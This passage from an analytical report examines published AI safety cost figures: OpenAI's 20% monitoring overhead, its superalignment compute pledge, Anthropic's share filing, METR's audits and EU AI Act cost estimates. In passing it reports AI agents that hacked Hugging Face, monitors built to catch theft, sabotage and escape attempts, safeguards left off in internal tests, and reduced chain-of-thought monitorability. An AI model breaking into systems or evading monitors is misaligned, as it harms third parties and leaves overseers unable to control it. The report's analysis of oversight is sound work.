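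The data cover one week and one kind of workload. They still show that honest accounts of the same restriction could report either a 59% cut or a 2% cut.

### What the investigation cost

OpenAI told the Black Hat security conference in early August that it had used 3 million GPU-hours to investigate the breach, equivalent to running about 8,900 of these AI chips for two weeks. The company had AI agents search more than 7 billion logs. For *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, Forlini (2026) asked three infrastructure experts to estimate the cost of the compute. They put it between $4 million and $15 million, depending on the type of chip, and she considered $7 million a safe estimate.

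Those are estimates of OpenAI's own costs. Forlini cites a report that OpenAI earns a 70% margin on compute, so customers pay about 3.3 times what OpenAI does. At customer prices, the $7 million would be about $23 million. She also warns that OpenAI may have taken the compute from its existing research budget without spending extra, in which case what it gave up was again the research it put off.

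The investigation suggests that monitoring may save compute as well as use it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that constantly checking agents' logs "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring". If better monitoring would have caught the agents early, OpenAI would have saved some of those GPU-hours and avoided the damage to its reputation. At a 20% overhead, 3 million GPU-hours is enough to monitor 15 million GPU-hours of inference. The 20% does not subtract the losses that monitoring prevents, so the net overhead is lower, but nobody can measure how much lower because the prevented incidents never happened.

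### Whether customers pay

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, a spokesperson told The Register that the cost of monitoring reflects internal research and that OpenAI will not pass it on to customers. The first claim is easy to accept because the base for the 20% figure consists of training, evaluation and OpenAI's own use of its models, and excludes customers' requests.

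The promise is almost impossible to check. OpenAI takes competitors, chip costs and demand into account when it sets prices, so no outsider could tell how much of a later price rise came from monitoring. Because the company does not expect a profit before 2030, either customers or investors must pay for the monitoring. The statement establishes at most that OpenAI planned no separate charge. It also does not cover delay, which customers do bear if the next model reaches them later.

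### The monitorability tax

The investigators rely partly on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. A developer can make that reasoning easier to follow by using a smaller model that reasons at length instead of a larger one. The smaller model needs extra compute to match the larger one, which OpenAI called the monitorability tax in December 2025.

The compute for an answer is roughly proportional to the model's size multiplied by the number of tokens it writes, so:

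monitorability tax ≈ (smaller model's size × its tokens) ÷ (larger model's size × its tokens) − 1

As an invented example, suppose the smaller model is a quarter of the size of the larger one and has to write six times as much to do equally well. Then the tax is 6 ÷ 4 − 1 = 50%. If it had to write only three times as much, it would use 25% less compute than the larger model and the tax would be negative, although users might wait longer for their answers. The real tax depends on which two models one compares.

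A monitoring overhead of 20% can completely exclude the extra inference needed to run a more readable model. If the less readable model uses 100 units of inference and the readable one uses 150, monitoring adds 20% of 150, or 30 units. The developer then uses 180 units, an alignment tax of 80%, but can truthfully report a monitoring overhead of 20% because that percentage is calculated from the 150 units.

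With Astra, OpenAI seems to have made the opposite choice. Fortune (2026) describes a reported design that uses less compute per prompt but leaves part of the model's reasoning outside ordinary language, where people cannot easily follow it. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation, in which OpenAI reports "a substantial decrease" from earlier models in how well monitors can use its chain of thought. The design may not be the only cause of this decrease.

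A saving like that also distorts the overhead percentage. If a more efficient model needs 80 units of inference instead of 100, and monitoring still takes 20, the overhead rises from 20% to 25% although nobody is spending more on safety. But there may also be less reasoning for the investigators to read, and the overhead could then fall because the monitoring had become worse.

### Why 20% and 1% cannot rank the companies

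Anthropic's estimate of about 1% for its classifiers and OpenAI's 20% for its monitors measure different things. Anthropic's classifiers screen customers' conversations, almost all of them harmless, for requests about a few types of weapon. OpenAI's monitors look for theft, sabotage and escape attempts by agents that the company is deliberately training and testing on difficult tasks, some of them in hacking. An investigator may have to read hours of activity to understand one suspicious step.

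The two safeguards do different jobs, and their overheads are percentages of different amounts of compute. If a company uses 50 units of compute to serve customers and 2 units for the internal inference it monitors, a 1% overhead on the first is 0.5 units and a 20% overhead on the second is 0.4, so the safeguard with the higher percentage would use less compute. A company could easily run both. Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic would require figures from both companies for the same kind of safeguard, measured on the same base.

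### Which way the interest ran

OpenAI had reasons to want a large figure. Its agents had hacked another company without its knowledge, and a high estimate would be evidence that it took this seriously. OpenAI could also briefly present itself as more careful than its main rival, Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that Anthropic had said days earlier that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. By 2 September Anthropic had paused some training as well, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

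OpenAI also had reasons to want a low estimate. Both companies were preparing to sell shares, and OpenAI was already losing money. Investors would not welcome a large permanent increase in the cost of research.

The published 20% suits both audiences because it sounds like a real sacrifice but could represent almost any amount of compute, since OpenAI did not disclose how much compute it monitors. The figure is also a share of monitored inference, which gives a higher percentage than the other obvious bases. It would have been smaller and less impressive as a share of the whole training run or of the company's compute.

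The same choice also has a good innocent explanation. Engineers who plan capacity need to know how much compute to add for each unit they monitor, and this ratio stays useful when the amount of monitored work changes, as it did every week in August. The figure was also preliminary, and OpenAI called it an estimate. If OpenAI had wanted to exaggerate its sacrifice, it could have put a number on the "great cost" of the pause and the rebuilding, which was probably the more impressive part.

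OpenAI's account of its motives is more questionable than its arithmetic. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and offered the pause as evidence that it was pacing its development. But Forlini reports that the company's framework had already committed it to pausing at the Critical level, so OpenAI was partly taking credit for keeping a promise. On balance, the 20% looks like an honest engineering estimate, and the main fault in how OpenAI presented it is that it didn't say how much compute was being monitored.

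### Who could check it

Two outsiders have come close to the missing number. David Rein of the evaluation group METR and Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI in July and August, with access to its code and engineers. One of their main aims was to estimate the fraction of agents' inference that OpenAI monitored (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*). Their 61-page report went to the company's staff and covered the system up to 21 July, before the expansion that the 20% describes. Their visit still shows that a company can let outsiders measure such things without publishing its code.

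A more regular check is possible in principle. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log all their computing by workload, in GPU-hours, with monitoring as a separate category. If the log also linked each monitoring job to the workload it covered, an auditor could divide the GPU-hours spent on monitoring by those spent on the workload and compare the result with 20%. The same log would show monitoring as a share of the company's total compute, which is what investors and most readers of the August headlines probably thought the 20% meant.

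## What companies say they spend on safety, and who has checked

OpenAI's 20% estimate for monitoring its models in August 2026 covers a single safeguard. Three years earlier, the company had promised the same percentage for its whole effort to control future AI. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, announced a new team to work on AI systems much smarter than people and said the company was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the next four years. A company's total spending on safety is harder to check than the overhead of one safeguard, because someone has to decide which work counts as safety.

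### A fifth of a fixed amount

The words "to date" fix the base at what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The South China Morning Post ran the news under a headline about a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, and many readers probably understood the promise that way. The two readings diverge quickly if the company grows. If total compute triples each year, 100 units become 2,700 after three years, and a fifth of the original amount is then:

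20 ÷ 2,700 = 0.74%

The wording also leaves the schedule open. According to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn 2024), a person familiar with the team's work said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1–2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth. The table shows what share of OpenAI's current compute the team would get under each reading, again assuming that the total triples each year.

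| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Share of all four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all compute | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% of the 2023 amount each year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.74% | 2.0% |
| 5% of the 2023 amount each year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.56% | 0.19% | 0.5% |
| 1% of the 2023 amount for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.33% | 0.11% | 0.63% | 0.5% |

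On the two narrowest readings, OpenAI could keep its promise with half a percent of the compute it used over the period. "Secured" might also include capacity OpenAI had ordered but not received, which would make the promise larger. The announcement gives no quantity of compute, so an outsider could not work out the size of the commitment on any reading.

There was a good reason for OpenAI to promise a fixed amount. The company could plan for that, whereas a promise of a fifth of an unknown future total might have been impossible to keep.

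### What the team received

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after less than a year. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn the team had never received anything close to 20% of the compute secured by July 2023. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more between budgets. Kahn's sources said the company's leaders routinely refused the team's requests.

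Leike, who had co-led the team, resigned that month and wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Kahn's other sources were anonymous, and they disagreed about when the trouble started. Five said it got worse after Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, while one said it had existed from the start. They had reason to stay anonymous, because OpenAI's separation agreements allowed it to take back the shares of former employees who criticised it. Altman said that he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it, but even an unenforced threat would make employees a less reliable check on a company's figures.

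OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike on X, thanking him and saying that OpenAI needed to keep strengthening its safety work to match each new model. In the passages Kahn quotes, they describe an approach based on testing models under development and do not mention the 20%.

In April 2026 the New Yorker reported that the team had actually received 1 to 2%. For scale, the research group Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024, and $1.8 billion on running its models. One to two percent of that $6.8 billion total is $68–136 million, and 20% is about $1.4 billion.

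Even if the 1–2% figure is accurate, it would not show whether OpenAI was on schedule. If it is a share of the compute OpenAI had at the time, and that total had not grown since July 2023, the team got less than half of what it was due under the 5%-a-year reading. If the total had tripled, 1–2% of it would equal 3–6% of the July 2023 amount, which might have been enough. If most of the compute was due in the fourth year, 1–2% at the start would have been on schedule in either case.

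OpenAI could also argue that compute other teams used for this research counts, and that the four years do not end until July 2027. It promised the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", called the new team its main bet, and said it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI introduced the team and the 20% in a single sentence of the same announcement, so readers had good reason to connect them. It also said there that this work was in addition to making current models such as ChatGPT safer, so it could not fairly count compute spent on the safety of those models.

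Most likely, the people who wrote the pledge meant it but did not control the budget, and its vague wording made it easy to neglect. Leike was one of them, and his later complaint suggests he had expected much more compute. A new team of about 25 might also have needed time before it could use a large allocation, though that would not explain why OpenAI refused requests for more. OpenAI got credit for the pledge in 2023, ten months before the first detailed report of the shortfall.

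### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the public must describe its finances and risks in much more detail than it would in a blog post. Anthropic states on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, that it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and against a public benefit, the responsible development of advanced AI. This lets Anthropic accept lower profits for the sake of safety, but investors cannot tell from this statement how much lower.

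Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risk factors in a filing of roughly 300 pages. Anthropic warns that its models could take harmful actions without human intervention, that its ability to measure how well aligned they are may decline, and that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. These are possible consequences of failing at safety, and the passages Nolan quotes on misaligned models give no figure for the compute, staff or delay involved in preventing such failures.

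Anthropic does acknowledge that its own restrictions may lose it some sales. It refused to let the US government use its models for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government then stopped using the models and designated the company a security risk. Anthropic warns in the filing that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or abandon purchases. Whether any lost sales count as part of the alignment tax depends on the definition, because the restriction limits who may use the model and for what, but doesn't make the model work less well.

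Anthropic's rule of keeping all Fable traffic for 30 days is closer to a safeguard, because the company uses the data to detect attacks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that Anthropic discusses the rule in the filing, and he lists it among several reasons for a disappointing third quarter, along with unpopular models and stronger competition from OpenAI. Revenue that quarter was $16.8 billion, so if the rule reduced sales by even 1%, Anthropic lost about $170 million, which its published trigger rates and compute overheads would not include.

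Mowshowitz's ten main conclusions from the filing include compute commitments of roughly $800 billion, but no figure for safety spending. He judges that Anthropic is "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety". That is one reader's impression, but it is what one would expect from a company addressing investors. In September, Amodei had publicly argued that the leading companies should slow down. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic tells investors that it will not slow down alone. The two positions are compatible, since Amodei was asking the whole industry to slow down, but each emphasis suits its audience.

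OpenAI's lawyers face the same drafting problem. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* names Cooley and Wachtell as the firms working on OpenAI's share offering.

### Why a wrong figure is risky in either direction

An article in The State of AI points out that talking about catastrophic risk used to have little downside for Anthropic and even helped its brand, whereas a company is legally liable for what it says in a prospectus. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement misstates a material fact or omits one that investors needed to avoid being misled. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company can be liable even if its mistake was innocent.

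Suppose a company understates the alignment tax by telling investors that its safeguards have little effect on its profit margin, when they use 10% of the compute that serves customers. Investors would pay too much for the shares and could sue when they found out.

A company that exaggerates its safety spending can mislead investors by making an expensive accident look less likely than it is. It would therefore be legally risky to promise 20% in a prospectus and then spend 1–2%, though OpenAI faced no such liability when it made its pledge in a blog post. A company that exaggerates how much revenue it loses to safety could also lead shareholders to sell too cheaply. The rules against securities fraud protect sellers as well as buyers, though such cases are less common.

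Vague warnings also carry some risk. US courts have allowed investors to sue over warnings that something "may" happen when it already had. A company whose safeguards have already delayed a product should be careful about describing such delays as merely possible.

A company can avoid most of these dangers by giving no figure. Accounting rules do not require a separate line for safety. Companies would normally count a classifier's compute as a cost of serving customers, and alignment research as research and development. An overhead of 1% may also be too small to be material. Liability makes the figures in a filing more trustworthy than those in a blog post, but it gives companies little reason to publish more of them.

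A filing is not an independent check either. Anthropic states on the cover of its prospectus, as US companies must, that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not passed judgment on the document's accuracy or adequacy.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

The most thorough outside examination of an AI company's internal figures so far looked at the speed of its research. It did not measure safety spending or the alignment tax, but it shows how a company's public statement can differ from its private one.

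Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that between 12 August and 29 October 2026, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They also held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data.

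METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Its main benchmark analysis gave a ratio of 1.9, but it also published the range that other defensible choices gave, from 1.1 to 2.9. Even an evaluator with no commercial interest therefore has a wide range of figures to choose from.

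METR also reviewed what Anthropic had told the public. In its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2 and considered it more likely too high than too low. But it added that a speed-up of more than 2 seemed plausible, which the public version left out. From the private figures, METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

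The public statement matched Anthropic's estimate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but the difference is tiny compared with the uncertainty. If errors in either direction were equally likely and typically about 0.2, there would be a 44% chance that the true speed-up was above 2. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which lowers that chance and gives the company an honest reason for its wording. Still, leaving out the caveat made the public version more reassuring than the private one. This seems a clearer example of shading than most published alignment tax figures, because outsiders could compare the two versions.

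METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but judged that the company might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in an amended share filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed, so it was not quite admitting that the August report had been wrong.

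In a May review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) had already found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak because of its small sample and how it framed the questions. In October, according to Brinsa, employees said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. If staff impressions can be that far from the company's measured progress, asking engineers how much safety work slows them down would be a poor way to estimate a development tax.

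### What METR could not show

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the assessment, the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying that this confidential information could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

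These terms are much better than silence, since readers know where the evidence is missing. But readers still have to take METR's word for a large part of the argument, and METR acknowledged that they had to do so more than would be ideal. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary.

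An audit of safety spending would probably meet the same objection. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information as examples of what the company considers commercially sensitive, and compute overhead is calculated from that kind of information. The concern has some basis. For example, OpenAI's percentages for the August restrictions were enough to work out how it split its compute between Astra and other models.

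### Proposals for independent audits

Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's description of the pledge does not mention spending. The company says evaluators need expertise and must be independent, so they cannot own its shares or depend on it financially. It works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with other organisations.

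EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have workspace, equipment and access to internal tools at Anthropic, and that the company can require some redactions. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests are especially important for measuring the alignment tax because companies often adjust their safeguards.

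backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* reproduces METR's account of a study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already let it test internal models and read non-public evidence. Each company received a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control. A similar arrangement could produce overhead figures that are comparable across companies, which no company can provide alone.

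Some researchers want more than voluntary access. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports a briefing by Alan Chan and Sam Manning of the think tank GovAI. Chan said that published safety tests may not represent how companies use their models internally, where key safeguards have sometimes been off. OpenAI acknowledged that key safeguards were off during the test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. An auditor checking an overhead estimate therefore has to establish where a safeguard runs as well as how much compute it uses. A classifier that adds 1% overhead to customer traffic adds none to internal work if the company switches it off there.

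### What an audit of safety overhead would need

The auditor would first need complete compute logs, like those Dean and Larsen propose, with every job labelled by purpose. The logged hours have to match the total the company's hardware can provide, or jobs could be missing. For example, 100,000 chips provide 72 million GPU-hours in a 30-day month, and the log should account for all of them, including idle time. The auditor should also inspect a random sample of jobs, since a company that wanted credit for safety could label ordinary research as alignment work. Much of this data must already exist, since OpenAI could hardly have set quarterly budgets and refused the superalignment team's requests without some record of who was using its chips.

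The second requirement is an agreed definition of safety spending and of the total it is measured against. Suppose a company uses 1,000 units of compute in a year, including 10 for classifiers, 15 for monitoring, 15 for alignment research and 60 for training with human feedback, which is only partly for safety. Safety accounts for 4% of the total if none of the feedback training counts and 10% if all of it does. An auditor could report both figures, but should choose the definitions before seeing the results so that the company can't argue for whichever figure it prefers.

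The auditor cannot measure lost performance from logs, so they would also need to compare results with and without the safeguards. Using the same tasks for both versions greatly reduces the number needed. If each version passes about 60% of tasks, measuring the difference to within half a percentage point takes about 74,000 tasks per version with separate samples. If both versions attempt the same tasks and the safeguards change the result on 3% of them, about 4,600 tasks are enough. For single questions, the auditor can generate one set of answers and then apply the classifiers to it. Long agent tasks need two full runs because an early intervention changes everything that follows.

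An auditor with access inside the company could also run private tests, such as ARC Prize's puzzles, on an isolated system and delete them afterwards. To include the effect of safety training, the auditor would also need a helpful-only version of the model.

Finally, the auditor needs the right to publish the results, including unfavourable ones. Companies could reasonably keep the number of chips secret, since readers need only the ratio to work out the overhead. If even the ratio would reveal too much, the auditor could round it or publish it some months later. Any remaining redactions should come with a statement of whether they affect the conclusion, as METR's did.

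These checks take modest labour. METR's work at Anthropic took roughly half a person-year, and an audit of one safeguard might take less. To check the superalignment pledge, an auditor would need to know only how much compute OpenAI had secured by 5 July 2023, how much its researchers have since used on the problem, and which projects it counts. OpenAI could provide all three before the pledge's four years end in July 2027.

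## Compliance cost estimates put to lawmakers

Lawmakers have to vote on a rule before anyone has complied with it, so they rely on cost forecasts, often from companies that gain if the rule looks expensive. An audit can measure what a safeguard costs only once it is running. In other industries, economists have compared forecasts of compliance costs with the actual costs.

### Forecasts and actual costs in other industries

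The best-known comparison of forecast and actual compliance costs is *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000). It covers 28 rules, mostly American ones on pollution and workplace safety. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for 3. The other 11 forecasts were either accurate, with the actual cost within 25% of the forecast, or impossible to judge.

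Regulators made these forecasts. The working paper *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999) leaves out industry's own forecasts because companies may overstate costs strategically, but it describes some evidence on them. A 1980 consultants' study found that US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) forecasts of capital spending on pollution control ranged from 26% below to 156% above what companies later reported. Industry's overestimates were somewhat larger, though the data were too coarse to prove much. Before a 1990 law limited sulphur dioxide from power stations, industry estimated costs as high as $1,500 per ton. By the late 1990s, a permit to emit a ton sold for about $150.

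Much of that gap came from innovation that nobody had predicted. Smoke-cleaning equipment removed about 95% of the sulphur dioxide, when analysts had expected 80–85%, and engineers found that old boilers could burn far more low-sulphur coal than expected. Sometimes the innovation was simple. When regulators set a limit for a pesticide residue in cattle, they expected farmers to have to destroy at least 17,000 animals, but the farmers took precautions and had to destroy only three.

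A company can give a high cost forecast in good faith. Few companies will work out the cheapest way to comply with a rule that may never pass, so their analysts quote the price of equipment already on the market. The forecast may also have been right when it was made. If industry protests delay a rule by several years, engineers have time to find something cheaper. Overestimates are also less likely to be corrected, because companies complain when a regulator's estimate is too low but have no reason to complain when it is too high.

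### Cheap because few complied

Harrington and colleagues found that rules from the EPA and the workplace safety agency OSHA cost less in total than forecast, largely because the rules removed less pollution than expected. Some companies didn't comply, and some had been polluting less than regulators thought. Forecasts of the cost per unit of pollution removed were too low about as often as too high.

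The working paper includes an invented example in which the verdict depends entirely on the base.

| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Plants covered | 100 | 200 |
| Cost per plant | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Total cost | $20 million | $20 million |
| Pollution removed, units per day | 7,500 | 5,000 |
| Cost per unit removed | $2,667 | $4,000 |

The forecast was twice the actual cost per plant, exactly right in total, and a third too low per unit of pollution. An industry group and an environmental group could each cite a different one of these comparisons and be telling the truth.

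The White House budget office (OMB) tested the finding in *Validating Regulatory Analysis* (2005), which covers 47 federal rules, including 15 from the earlier sample by Harrington and colleagues. In one of the shared rules, OSHA had told steel companies to control fumes from coke ovens with engineering changes that turned out not to be feasible. Harrington and colleagues counted the total cost as overestimated because companies spent much less than OSHA had forecast. OMB counted it as underestimated because actually meeting the standard would have cost more than forecast. The two reviews disagree in the same way about a rule on lead in smelters.

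| Review | Rules | Forecast too high | Forecast too low | Accurate or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues, total cost | 28 | 14 | 3 | 11 |
| OMB, cost | 47 | 16 | 12 | 19 |
| Fraas and colleagues, unit cost | 13 | 4 | 2 | 7 |

The small excess of cost overestimates in OMB's count comes entirely from one study of energy standards for appliances. Without that study, there are 12 overestimates and 12 underestimates. OMB found a much stronger bias in estimates of benefits, which were too high for 19 rules and too low for 2.

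The last row is from Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*. They reviewed peer-reviewed research on 13 EPA rules and declined to say whether forecasts are generally too high or too low. Two of the three work at the EPA, so they had some reason to defend its forecasts, but they reported plenty of mistakes. For 10 of the 13 rules, companies complied differently from how the agency expected. Car makers, for example, switched to cleaner paints when the EPA had expected most of them to install expensive equipment. For renewable fuel, by contrast, the agency had counted on a cheap new kind of ethanol that never became available in quantity. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits across 34 comparisons.

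Forecasts overestimate the cost of regulation somewhat more often than they underestimate it, but not always, contrary to popular belief. Overestimates are most consistent for flexible rules, such as tradable permits, that let companies choose how to comply. None of these reviews covers AI, and all of them rely on whichever rules someone happened to study.

Anthropic's classifiers are an example of how an honest forecast of compliance costs could be wrong. If a legislature had considered requiring them in early 2025, the company could have given its best published figure, 23.7% extra compute. A year later it put the overhead at about 1%, so the forecast would have been many times too high even though no one had shaded it.

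### The EU AI Act and the €31 billion

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its heaviest duties fall on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a university place. These providers must use suitable data, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight, and have the system assessed before they sell it. The Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), which accompanied the proposal, drew on the *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* by researchers at the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies.

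Three months later, Mueller (2021) estimated in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* that the Act would cost €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Mueller worked at the Center for Data Innovation, part of a US think tank that Tech Monitor describes as pro-industry. The €31 billion figure made headlines in Europe and the US.

The researchers behind the official study replied in CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021). They had estimated that compliance would add up to 17% to the cost of a high-risk system. Mueller, they concluded, had probably multiplied that 17% by an upper estimate of all AI investment in Europe from 2021 to 2025:

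17% × all AI investment = €31 billion

That implies investment of about €182 billion. But the researchers had assumed that only 10% of AI systems would be high-risk, and the Commission expected between 5% and 15%. The table shows the results of the same method for different shares.

| Share of AI investment that is high-risk | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| 100%, as in the €31 billion | €31 billion |
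| 35% | €10.9 billion |
| 15% | €4.7 billion |
| 10% | €3.1 billion |
| 5% | €1.6 billion |

The 35% figure is Mueller's own. When the Commission objected that he had counted all AI, he told Tech Monitor that up to 35% of the European economy was in sectors the Act listed as high-risk, and called the Commission's 10% arbitrary. He had a point about the 10%, and CEPS agreed that others could reasonably dispute it. He also argued that the definitions were vague and that regulators could lengthen the list. But even if all AI in those sectors were high-risk, his method would give about a third of his total. CEPS added that the Act covers particular uses, not whole sectors. In education, for instance, it covers systems that grade students or decide admissions, but not timetabling tools.

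Tech Monitor reports a predicted 20% fall in investment, or €10.9 billion, over the same five years. But 20% of €182 billion is about €36 billion, so the two figures either have different bases or cover different periods.

### What companies would have done anyway

The 17% applies only to a company that doesn't already meet any of the requirements. Most companies test their product's accuracy before selling it, whether or not the law requires it, and CEPS treated such work as business as usual and left it out of its main estimate. If companies were already doing half of what the Act required, the €3.1 billion would fall to about €1.6 billion.

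Mueller replied that if companies already do these things, there is less need for the law. The Commission answered that fundamental rights and safety can't depend on companies' good will. Each side raised a point the other preferred to leave out. A law that mostly requires what companies already do costs those companies little, but it also achieves little for them. Its costs and benefits both come mainly from the companies that were doing less. Anyone who uses business as usual to lower a cost estimate should therefore lower the benefit estimate too. Harrington and colleagues found the same link between cost and benefit in pollution rules.

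The biggest disagreement over small companies was about quality management systems, the written procedures and records for checking that a company's products meet the rules. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Mueller said his figure included the cost of one. Commission staff said theirs did not, because most companies making AI systems already had one and including the cost would be misleading.

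The Center's press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, warned that a typical small or mid-sized company with a high-risk system would face costs of up to €400,000. CEPS had estimated that a quality management system would cost €193,000–330,000 to set up from scratch and €71,400 a year to maintain, and suspected that Mueller had added the maintenance figure to the top of the setup range. The Commission told Tech Monitor that CEPS's estimate came from a medical device expert who had a 100-employee company in mind, while Mueller had applied it to companies with up to 50 employees.

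The €400,000 figure is too high for a typical company. It is too low for the unusual company it describes, because it covers set-up and only one year of maintenance. Over five years, a company starting from nothing would pay up to 330,000 + 5 × 71,400 = €687,000, or about €137,000 per product if it sold five high-risk products under one system. A company that already had a system for its other products would pay much less.

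### Was the €31 billion an honest mistake?

ITIF's €31 billion estimate may have been an honest mistake at first. CEPS acknowledged that its study contained an upper bound for all AI systems with no allowance for business as usual, and a hurried reader could have mistaken that for the main result. ITIF's *How Much Will Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021) also lists costs that Mueller left out because he couldn't quantify them, such as entrepreneurs leaving Europe. Someone who believed those costs were large might have considered €31 billion cautious.

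But according to CEPS, Mueller's report said the Commission's own assessment had concluded that the Act would add 17% to "all AI spending". The assessment had not concluded this, and misstating a source is worse than shading, whether or not Mueller knew the statement was false. The error favoured the conclusion his organisation would prefer. He also kept the total after the Commission had explained the problem, and defended it with a percentage that didn't support it. This is the worst response to correction of any publisher discussed so far.

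CEPS also had an interest, because it was defending its own work for a client that wanted the law to pass. But its arithmetic is easy to check, and it volunteered that reasonable people could argue for higher or lower costs.

### The same number in 2026

The total was still in use more than four years after the correction. In March 2026, while the EU was negotiating amendments to simplify the Act, the head of the trade association DIGITALEUROPE argued for postponing the Act's deadlines in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026). The headline repeats the old total, but the article gives no source for it and doesn't mention it again. Editors often write headlines, so this may not have been her choice.

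Her association's own estimate is €3.3 billion a year, or €16.5 billion over five years, about half the headline figure. She writes that complying "costs" this much, but she was asking for a delay to deadlines that had not yet passed, so at least part of the €3.3 billion must have been a forecast. Any claim about the savings from simplification is only as reliable as the cost estimate behind it. If the €3.3 billion is right, postponing every duty in the Act for a year would save companies at most that amount, and some of the savings would only be delayed spending.

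Bonefeld-Dahl puts the initial costs for a company of 50 workers at €320,000 to €600,000, followed by up to €150,000 a year. She credits the lower figure to the official 2021 study, but it is close to the top of that study's range for a company starting from nothing. The upper figure matches the sum of three amounts in her footnote, from a study by the German AI Association. One of them, €300,000, appears there as an annual operating cost. If she added them up, she counted a yearly expense as part of the initial cost and then added more yearly expenses.

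Her examples are more persuasive than her totals. A manufacturer kept losing production at night because animals set off its safety barriers. It developed an AI camera to tell animals from people, looked at what the Act would require, and dropped the project. No estimate of compliance spending would include that loss, because the company never complied. Harrington and colleagues similarly concede in their working paper that regulators' forecasts usually leave out discouraged investment and innovation, and that in some economic models the full long-run cost of regulation is 30–50% above direct spending. Industry is right that official figures omit these costs, but the omission doesn't justify multiplying the costs they do include by ten.

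### Paperwork is not the alignment tax

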